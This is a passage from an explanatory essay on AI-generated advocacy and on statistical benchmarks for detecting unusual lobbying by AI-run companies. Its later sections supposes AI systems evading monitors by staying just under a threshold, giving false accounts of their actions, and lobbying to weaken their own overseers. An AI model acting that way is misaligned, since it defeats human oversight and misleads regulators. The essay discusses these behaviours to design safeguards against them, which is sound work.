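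In the best-documented recent case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times story in Government Technology, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. An agenda item normally attracts a handful at most. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

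Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) recalls that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their decisions. But the campaign counted almost 40 local governments that also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Five answers are also too few to show how many messages were false. CiviClick's chief executive described outreach to more than half a million people, so some senders were probably real people using software to write faster. It is still unclear how much the campaign relied on AI.

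Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, is also a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. Klink did not say who paid or how much. The campaign connects a lobbying firm's partner with an AI-powered platform, but it does not show that lobbying firms have handed their work to AI agents. Good independent evidence on that is hard to find. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, predicts that agents will have a growing influence on lobbying.

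Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that AI and other automation had helped produce large volumes of comments on energy projects and environmental rules, and that some agencies were considering screening systems, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Comments in two technical FCC proceedings looked different. An AI detector classed 131 of 144 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. However, detectors make mistakes, and few people had any reason to flood these proceedings.

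One of the partly AI-written filings came from the satellite company Embratel. The detector found almost no AI text in the sections on the company and its main legal arguments, but a good deal in the more routine sections that followed. If that reading is right, AI replaced some of the paid drafting without adding to the number of comments, and the filing would look normal to an observer even though it may have cost less.

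A large volume of comments can also be genuine. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants, and Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* found that form letters made up only about 16% of the first 51,000 published comments. But a search for form letters would miss a campaign that used AI to write each letter separately.

### What a free letter proves

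Even an unopened letter used to show an official that the writer had cared enough to spend an evening on it. In the signalling example with the brake rule, the official could believe a request for an exemption only because lobbying was expensive. When lobbying cost $50,000, the official granted a quarter of the requests. If it cost $50, by the same reasoning, the official would grant only one request in 4,000, since any higher rate would make bluffing profitable for every company. If it cost nothing, every company would ask, and the official would learn nothing from the requests.

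Officials can still learn from AI-written advocacy when it makes claims they can check. For example, brake test results are just as useful when AI writes the cover letter, if the tests took place and someone can repeat them.

For other claims, officials may turn to signals that software cannot mass-produce. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings and less on the amount of mail they receive. A meeting takes an hour of an official's time however little the company spent preparing for it, and a lobbyist with a long record of honesty has a reputation to lose. Meetings and lobbyists with such records could therefore become more valuable, as could officials' former colleagues who can arrange meetings.

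A company's total spending might then stay the same while what it pays for changes greatly. Suppose the freight company spends $300,000 of its $400,000 on research and drafting and $100,000 on lobbyists with contacts at the agency. AI cuts the cost of research and drafting to $30,000, and competition for well-connected lobbyists raises the cost of hiring them to $370,000. The company still reports $400,000, but nearly all of it now pays for access.

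### Whether an AI-made contact counts as lobbying

In the United States, an email that software writes and sends could well be a lobbying contact. The law's definition (GovInfo) includes electronic communications and does not require a person to have typed them. It covers messages about permits and licences as well as legislation (PolicyRisk's copy of the statute). Another part of the law (OpenJurist, *2 USC 1609*) places duties on any "person or entity" that makes a contact, so an organization can make one.

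Registration depends on having a lobbyist. The U.S. House of Representatives glossary describes a lobbying firm as having one or more individuals who meet the definition of a lobbyist. If software makes all the contacts, a company could argue that it has no lobbyist and need not register. An official might answer that the employee who approves the messages is making the contacts. But an employee who approves a week's messages in an hour would fall far short of spending 20% of their working time on lobbying.

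The Clerk of the House has no power to issue definitive opinions on the law, so a court or Congress would have to settle the question. The *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would extend the law to more individuals and activities, but covering more individuals would not by itself extend it to software.

Much AI-written advocacy would stay outside the US register even if Congress closed this gap. The law exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding, and it does not cover lobbying of local bodies such as the air district's board.

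The EU's definition depends more on an activity's purpose. The 2021 agreement covers efforts by people or organizations to influence EU policy or decisions, including communication campaigns, so a company's AI-written emails should qualify. But EU officials can receive emails from unregistered companies, so some emails may go unrecorded despite the broader definition.

### Measures to use beside dollars

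The agency could count how often the AI-run company contacts its staff by checking its own inboxes, but outsiders would have difficulty doing so because private emails leave no public trace. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an AI-powered platform called Speak4 sent messages about air rules directly to individual board members, according to the advocates' statement in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents Identities* (2026). A watchdog group had to obtain 85 of the emails. Contact counts also treat a two-line question and a 50-page proposal as equal.

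The number of meetings is harder to inflate because officials have limited time, but published lists are incomplete. They leave out chance conversations and many meetings with junior staff, and a company can send its trade association instead of attending itself.

Although public comments are easier to find, they are harder to count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a flaw in the US government's main comment website. Anyone who attached a file could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. An aircraft maintenance order that would normally attract a few comments still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. The site removed this option in September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. The number of posted comments is a safer measure, although some agencies post one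 letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

Even accurate totals must be compared with a baseline of their own. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that published comments on federal rules rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Much of the later period came before chatbots were common, so AI cannot explain the whole rise. As with lobbying budgets, a few very large values dominate the total.

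Researchers often filter out weak comments by length. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), for example, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier work had found that such comments seldom have much substance. This filter was reasonable when writing a long comment took effort, but software can now turn one paragraph into ten pages at almost no cost.

Tracking what agencies do with comments may be more informative. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies disagreed with 35% of the comments they responded to and fully agreed with 25%, so a response is a poor sign of influence. They also found that when a comment concerned a provision the agency had added, the agency used the comment's wording in the final rule 26% of the time. The freight official could check whether the AI-run company's phrases keep appearing in new rules. But two companies may suggest the same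 words, and the better-known one may deserve the credit.

Cheap advocacy makes it possible for companies to pursue smaller prizes, and the number of bills or issues a company lobbies on could show whether it is doing so. But the mention of a bill in a report reveals little about how much work the company did on it. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, counted 54,713 US bills that had attracted lobbying. Organizations had lobbied no more than five times on about a third of these bills, and more than 1,000 times on 893 of them. A company that lists ten obscure bills may be doing less lobbying than one that lists a single major bill. The researchers also suspect that the records omit some lobbying.

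Finally, an observer could count the former officials a company hires. US filings list lobbyists' earlier government posts. For example, one filing on artificial intelligence, displayed by ProPublica, names three lobbyists who had all worked in Congress. This measure should remain useful if access becomes more valuable, because software cannot produce more former officials. But some lobbyists fail to disclose their old jobs, and the count misses former officials who advise a company without registering as lobbyists.

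## Building a benchmark from comparable firms

Reported spending is the easiest measure to build a benchmark from, because registers record it for thousands of companies. The freight official could estimate whether a company like the AI-run one would lobby and how much it would spend. The official could then measure how far the AI-run company's actual spending differs from that estimate, and check whether its competitors' spending changed in the same way.

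Suppose the AI-run freight company had $1.44 billion in revenue last year and holds $4 million of federal contracts. It has lobbied for several years and has just raised its spending from $200,000 to $400,000. A new licensing rule and a bill on truck weights are pending. The coefficients below are illustrative. A real benchmark would estimate them only from the records of human-run companies, so that the AI-run company could not influence its own baseline.

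### Whether a company like this would lobby

Most companies report no lobbying, and zero has no logarithm, so one equation for spending works badly. A two-part model handles whether a company lobbies separately from how much it spends. The first part gives the probability p that a company files a lobbying report:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = −3 + 0.8 ln(R) + 0.2 ln(1 + C) + 0.3B + 5L

R is the company's revenue last year in billions of dollars, C is the value of its federal contracts in millions of dollars, and B is the number of major pending bills and rules that affect it. L is 1 if the company lobbied last year and 0 if it did not. A full version would add a term for each industry.

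For the freight company, p is 96%. If it had not lobbied last year, p would be only 14%. The difference is large because companies that lobby rarely stop, as Kerr and colleagues found. An online shop with $1 million in revenue, no contracts and no pending bills would have about a one in 5,000 chance of filing a report, so any report from it would be surprising, whatever the amount.

The official could try other predictors. Hill, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants and Effects of Corporate Lobbying*, studied listed American companies from 1998 to 2011 and found that companies lobbied more if they were larger, had more investment opportunities or belonged to concentrated industries. They lobbied less if they had more cash flow, more debt or more politicians likely to represent their interests, or were based farther from their state capital.

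Pending legislation is the hardest predictor to measure, since thousands of bills go nowhere. Slobozhan and colleagues trained a model to distinguish lobbied bills from unlobbied ones. For the most heavily lobbied bills, it classified up to 88% correctly and scored a lobbied bill above an unlobbied one up to 95% of the time. An official could use scores like these to decide which bills belong in B, instead of relying on the bills the AI-run company chose to lobby on.

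### How much it would spend

The second part of the model covers only companies that lobby:

ln(expected spending) = ln($200,000) + 0.5 ln(R) + 0.1 ln(1 + C) + 0.15B − 0.4N

N is 1 for a company that began lobbying in the past three years. The formula includes it because newcomers usually spend less at first. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so each factor scales a starting figure of $200,000.

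| Factor | Freight company | Multiplies expected spending by |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.44 billion | 1.20 |
| Federal contracts | $4 million | 1.17 |
| Pending bills and rules | 2 | 1.35 |
| Newcomer | No | 1.00 |

The result is about $380,000, so the company's $400,000 is close to what the model expects.

The 0.5 on revenue is an assumption. McCarty and Shahshahani found that lobbying rises less than proportionally with revenue, which fits any value between 0 and 1. Lincoln measured the effect of size in dollars, not percentages.

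The model uses last year's revenue because lobbying may itself raise revenue. By Huneeus and Kim's estimate, a company that doubled its lobbying would gain about 24% in revenue. If the model used current revenue, that gain would raise the company's expected lobbying spending by 11%.

The equation also leaves out last year's spending, although it would predict this year's spending very well, because including it would make a company that had overspent for five years look normal in the sixth.

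### Scoring the gap

The residual is the gap between a company's actual and predicted spending, measured in logarithms:

residual = ln(actual spending) − ln(expected spending)

The freight company's residual is ln(400,000 ÷ 380,000), or about 0.05. To judge whether 0.05 is large, the official needs the residuals of similar companies. Here are nine human-run competitors, with spending in thousands of dollars.

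| Company | Last year | This year | Expected this year | Residual | Change in log spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 330 | −1.71 | 0.41 |
| B | 70 | 130 | 350 | −0.99 | 0.62 |
| C | 80 | 180 | 330 | −0.61 | 0.81 |
| D | 150 | 290 | 390 | −0.30 | 0.66 |
| E | 240 | 380 | 380 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| F | 260 | 540 | 360 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| G | 600 | 930 | 380 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| H | 1,300 | 1,230 | 370 | 1.20 | −0.06 |
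| I | 1,400 | 2,800 | 380 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| **AI-run** | 200 | 400 | 380 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, is a poor choice here because one huge budget can inflate it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is safer. The official finds the competitors' median residual, which is 0, then lists how far each residual is from it and takes the median of those distances, which is 0.90. If company I had mistakenly declared $28 million, neither number would change. The score is

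score = (company's residual − median residual) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the residuals follow a bell curve. The AI-run company scores 0.05 ÷ 1.33, or about 0.04. If the official investigates scores above 3, the company would have to spend more than $20 million a year to be investigated, so this test would catch only extremely large budgets.

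Real data would probably not give a much sharper test. Lincoln's equations include a separate term for each company's usual level of lobbying but still leave about a quarter of the variation in spending unexplained. The spread also depends on the industry. Average spending is 2.2 times the median in services and 6.2 times the median in manufacturing. If spending is lognormally distributed, these ratios imply standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.9 in the logarithm of spending. A manufacturer's spending must therefore be much farther from its industry's median than a service company's to stand out.

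### Comparing the change with competitors' changes

A company's change in spending is often easier to judge than its level, because lasting differences between companies drop out. The official applies the same formula to the last column of the table:

change score = (company's change − median change) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD of changes)

The competitors' median change is 0.62, so the typical competitor raised its spending by 86%. The MAD is 0.16, so the AI-run company's score is (0.69 − 0.62) ÷ 0.24, or about 0.3. It would have needed to spend about $755,000 this year to score 3.

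A simpler rule would be to investigate any company whose lobbying spending rises by more than $150,000 in a year. That would flag the AI-run company and companies F, G and I. The peer-adjusted rule flags none of them, because nearly every company in the industry is responding to the same licensing rule.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose that in a quiet year the competitors' median change is 0.02 and the scaled spread is 0.10. If the AI-run company raises its lobbying spending from $200,000 to $300,000, the dollar rule doesn't flag the $100,000 rise, but the company's change score is (0.41 − 0.02) ÷ 0.10, or 3.9.

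All ten changes must cover the same quarters. Conway and colleagues found that lobbying tends to increase during the parts of the presidential cycle when policymaking is most active, so comparing one company's busy year with another's quiet year would create a false difference.

Peers may also explain less in practice than they do in this example. Lincoln found that 98% of the variation in spending growth is specific to each company, which suggests that competitors' spending does not always rise and fall together, although the industries in that analysis were very broad.

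### Trying the method on AI companies

People run Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, so the recent growth in their lobbying spending is a useful test of how often the method would raise a false alarm about an AI-run company. Anthropic's spending rose 114% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, a log change of 0.76. OpenAI's and Nvidia's roughly doubled. Meta's hardly changed, and Google's rose from $3.2 million to the $3.57 million reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

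| Companies compared with Anthropic | Their median increase | Scaled spread | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Google | 7% | 0.06 | 12 |
| OpenAI and Nvidia | Just under 100% | 0.02 to 0.03 | About 3 to 4 |
| All four | About 48% | 0.44 | 0.85 |

The second row is misleading because OpenAI and Nvidia grew at such similar rates that even a tiny difference from them gets a high score. Anthropic grew only slightly faster than they did. Two companies are too few to measure a spread. If the official set a minimum spread of 0.24, as in the freight example, Anthropic would score 0.3 against OpenAI and Nvidia and 2.9 against Meta and Google. None of the three comparisons would then flag it, though one would come close.

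The choice of peers will continue to matter because Meta's lobbying budget has stayed flat. The company spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Adjusting for size makes the answer less certain. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 14 times what it was a year earlier. With the freight model's revenue elasticity of 0.5, that growth alone would multiply expected lobbying by about 3.7. Actual lobbying only slightly more than doubled, so Anthropic would be lobbying less than expected.

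Lincoln's estimate of $48 in yearly lobbying for each extra $1 million in yearly sales gives the opposite answer. It predicts a rise of about $360,000 a quarter, roughly a third of the actual $1.05 million. Neither equation was designed for a company that grows fourteenfold in a year, so officials should not trust a size adjustment this far outside the range of ordinary companies.

Nvidia is a clearer case. Its lobbying budget rose to $4.9 million in 2025, seven times its 2024 level, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is a log change of 1.95, which would exceed a sensible threshold in a comparison with almost any group of established technology companies. But an official checking the flag would have found an ordinary commercial reason within minutes, the pending decision on chip sales to China.

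A better test would be to predict spending before the reports arrive, because someone who has already seen the spending can explain almost any figure. In October 2026 the White House launched a task force on AI, and the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both events should raise lobbying in the last quarter of the year. An official could record an expected figure for each company now and compare it with the reports due in January.

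### Precedents in accounting and card fraud

Accountants have used residuals to look for manipulated profits since the 1990s. A company's profit includes accruals, which are amounts it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Managers have some freedom in estimating them. In *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (1991), Jennifer Jones modelled normal accruals as

accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in revenue ÷ assets) + c × (property and equipment ÷ assets) + residual

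where assets are those at the start of the year. Jones studied American companies seeking protection from imports. The government was more likely to grant it if they looked unprofitable, and their residuals were unusually low in the year of the investigation, as if managers had held reported profits down. The study is an encouraging precedent because the companies were trying to influence what an overseer saw, and the residuals revealed it.

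The model did less well in later tests. In *Detecting Earnings Management* (1995), Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested several versions of it. The false-alarm rate was about right for companies chosen at random but too high for companies with extreme financial performance. The tests also had little power to detect manipulation worth 1% to 5% of a company's assets, which is a serious amount. Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2005) proposed comparing each company with another in its industry that had a similar return on assets, which reduces false alarms for companies with extreme performance.

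An AI-run company might well grow unusually fast or have unusually low costs. The accounting record suggests that a lobbying benchmark would be least reliable for this kind of company. An early example of the problem is that different ways of adjusting Anthropic's lobbying for size give conflicting results. The official should therefore match firms on growth as well as size where possible.

Banks face a similar problem in detecting stolen payment cards. In peer-group analysis, which Bolton and Hand described in 2001, a bank finds the accounts whose past spending most resembled a given customer's, then checks whether the customer's spending departs from theirs. If the whole group spends more in December, the bank doesn't flag a similar increase by the customer. The official could choose peers in the same way, by finding companies whose lobbying rose and fell with the freight company's in earlier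 years, regardless of their industry code.

Card fraud is much easier to learn from, however. A bank that suspects fraud can call the customer and often find out the same day whether it was right. Over millions of transactions, it can adjust its system to catch more thieves and bother fewer customers. An overseer of AI-run companies would have few cases and might never find out which companies had drifted.

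Excess lobbying has no comparable record as a warning sign. Researchers generally estimate equations like the ones above to explain lobbying, not to pick out individual companies for investigation. Velazquez's (2022) dissertation, *The Implications of Corporate Political Activism and Governance*, suggests what a residual might contain in human-run firms. Velazquez found that unusually overconfident chief executives who also chaired the board tended to spend 36% more on lobbying. Neither overconfidence nor chairing the board had an effect alone. A model without a measure of personality would leave that extra spending in the residual, where it would look like any other unexplained spending.

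### Forty false alarms a year

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose an overseer scores 1,000 companies every quarter, and 1% of sound companies exceed the threshold by chance each time:

1,000 companies × 4 quarters × 1% = 40 false flags a year

If one company has drifted and the test is certain to flag it once, the overseer has 41 flags to examine and only one is real. If each takes three working days, the overseer spends about 120 working days finding one case. If the test has only a 50% chance of catching the drifted company, then half the time it will produce only the 40 false flags.

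Bolton and Hand give a similar example for card fraud in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002). If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent and a system correctly classifies 99% of both legitimate and fraudulent transactions, 91% of the transactions it flags will be legitimate.

With a higher threshold that only 0.1% of sound companies exceeded, the overseer would have four false flags a year instead of 40, but would probably miss a drifted company that only doubled its lobbying. Scores above 3 should occur by chance more often than the once in 740 tries predicted by a bell curve, because extreme changes in lobbying are more common than under such a curve and a spread calculated from nine peers is itself uncertain. It would be safer to estimate the false-alarm rate by calculating past scores for human-run companies and counting how many exceeded each possible threshold.

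The 40 flags may involve far fewer than 40 companies. If the overseer compares the latest four quarters with the previous four, one large payment can keep a company above the threshold for up to a year. In the extreme case, ten companies account for all 40 flags, which makes the work easier. But a second flag in the next quarter adds little evidence, because it may reflect the same payment.

### When peers are few or move together

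If AI-run companies took over most of an industry, few human-run competitors would be left for comparison. The official could then use human-run companies in other industries or countries with similar rules, or data saved today, but both substitutes would become less reliable as conditions changed.

A benchmark based on peers also fails if all the peers change together. Suppose every freight company quadruples its lobbying over five years. Each one would still score close to zero every year because it resembles the others. Lobbying on AI policy may already be changing this quickly. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record.

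Keeping a second baseline from a fixed year, adjusted for inflation and company size, would reveal the quadrupling. That would give a legislature a reason to look at the whole industry, though the baseline would not explain the increase, and an industry can have good reasons to lobby four times as much.

Competitors may also lobby more in response to the company under examination. If the AI-run company starts lobbying for an exemption that would hurt its rivals, they might double their own lobbying to stop it. The official would then see ten similar increases and conclude that nothing unusual had happened. Quarterly reports can show which company increased its lobbying first. Freight companies in another market would make a better comparison because they have no reason to respond.

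A single firm's lobbyist count can also change sharply between quarters. Alphabet had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 111 in the second, according to Issue One (2026), while Meta had 86 in both. A benchmark based only on Alphabet would have risen by about 26% in three months.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems but raises others. If people ran the freight company until two years ago, its earlier lobbying reflects their decisions, so the official can compare the change after the handover with the change at competitors over the same period. But owners may hand over control at the same time as they enter a new market or cut staff, and either could change what the company needs from government.

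A young company has too little history to serve as its own baseline, and its lobbying may have risen throughout that history. Anthropic increased its lobbying every quarter from the end of 2023 until the last quarter of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. Its lobbying would have looked unusual almost all the time compared with its own average, but only when it stopped growing compared with its own trend.

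A capable AI system could also learn the threshold and stay below it. In the freight example, a company could increase its lobbying by 50% more than its competitors every year and score only about 1.7 each time. After five years, its lobbying would have grown 7.6 times as much as theirs. Adding up the yearly differences would reveal this, so an overseer should track the running total as well as the latest change.

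None of these repairs makes ordinary lobbying harmless, so a benchmark can't replace rules about what any company may do to influence its regulator.

### Lobbying aimed at the company's own overseers

A total that mixes fuel taxes, road building and software inspections is a poor measure of whether a company is trying to weaken its overseer. The official could instead calculate

oversight share = contacts about the overseer's powers over the company ÷ all contacts with the overseer

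The overseer's powers include inspections, access to records, fines and licence suspensions, along with its budget and staff. This share cannot be calculated from US lobbying reports, but the agency could estimate it from its own meeting records.

Suppose that one in ten of the competitors' meetings with the licensing agency concerns its inspection powers, compared with six of the AI-run company's 20. If each of the company's meetings independently had a one-in-ten chance of concerning those powers, six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. The company's $400,000 budget looked ordinary, so comparing total spending would not have shown this difference. But meetings are rarely independent, and a single disputed inspection could easily lead to five of the six.

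Ordinary companies also lobby their overseers more when those overseers act against them. Velazquez found that firms facing more regulatory penalties spent more on lobbying the following year. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an industry lobbies harder when a proposed rule is further from what it wants, so a strict agency should expect more pressure than a lenient one. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met Commerce Department officials in the second quarter of 2026. In June, the department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, and almost any company would have tried to talk to the department after that.

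It therefore helps to separate lobbying about a decision from lobbying about the power to make decisions. A company that contests a $50,000 fine wants its money back, while one that asks the agency to give up its right to read software records is trying to limit what the agency can learn about it in future. The second request deserves attention even if it costs almost nothing to make. It also matters whether the company wants more oversight or less. As POGO points out, some AI companies favour more, and a company that asks for stricter inspections would have a high oversight share without trying to escape supervision.

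The share would be most useful as a second test. Suppose 5% of sound companies have an unusually high share of contacts opposing the agency's powers. If this were unrelated to their spending, flagging only companies that meet both tests would cut the 40 false flags to two. If a drifted company had an 80% chance of meeting both, about 29% of the remaining flags would be real, compared with at most 2.4% with the first test alone.

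The two signs would often appear together, because a company under investigation has reason to spend more and to challenge the investigators' powers. The true improvement from using both would therefore be smaller, but probably still worth having. A company could also lower its share by booking many meetings on unrelated topics, such as road signs, or by letting a trade association make the awkward requests. So the agency should track the number of such contacts as well as the share, and ask associations on whose behalf they are making each request.

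### What should follow a flag

The official should check the data first, since this takes an hour and needs nobody's cooperation. The company may have changed its reporting method, bought a competitor or filed a corrected report. Next, the official should look for an event that explains the rise, starting with the agency's own files on fines, inspections and new rules.

If neither explains it, the official can ask the company for a breakdown by issue, the benefit it expects, and the name of the person who approved the spending. In an AI-run company, the last answer may be the most revealing. If the owner can explain the campaign and says it was their own idea, that removes much of the concern, although the owner's aims may still be bad for the public. It is a problem if the owner first learns about the campaign from the official's letter, even when the amount is normal.

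At that point, the official would want to see the instructions the owner gave the AI system and the system's records of how it chose to lobby. The system's own explanation is not enough, because a system that had drifted might give a false one. While the inquiry continues, the owner could require a person to approve each new political expense, which would be a small burden for a sound company.

A high score should never lead directly to a penalty. The US Constitution protects companies' right to make their case to the government, and automatic fines would punish some companies for lobbying more than usual in a busy year. They would also give agencies an easy way to silence critics. The agency that a company is lobbying should not investigate alone, because its staff may resent a campaign against their powers, or the campaign may already have persuaded them. An auditor or another agency could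 review the case.

The overseer should also record how each inquiry ends, to learn how many flags were false, and examine a few randomly chosen companies with normal scores. These random checks would provide some evidence about missed cases, but if one company in 1,000 had drifted, checking 20 in a year would have only a 2% chance of finding it.
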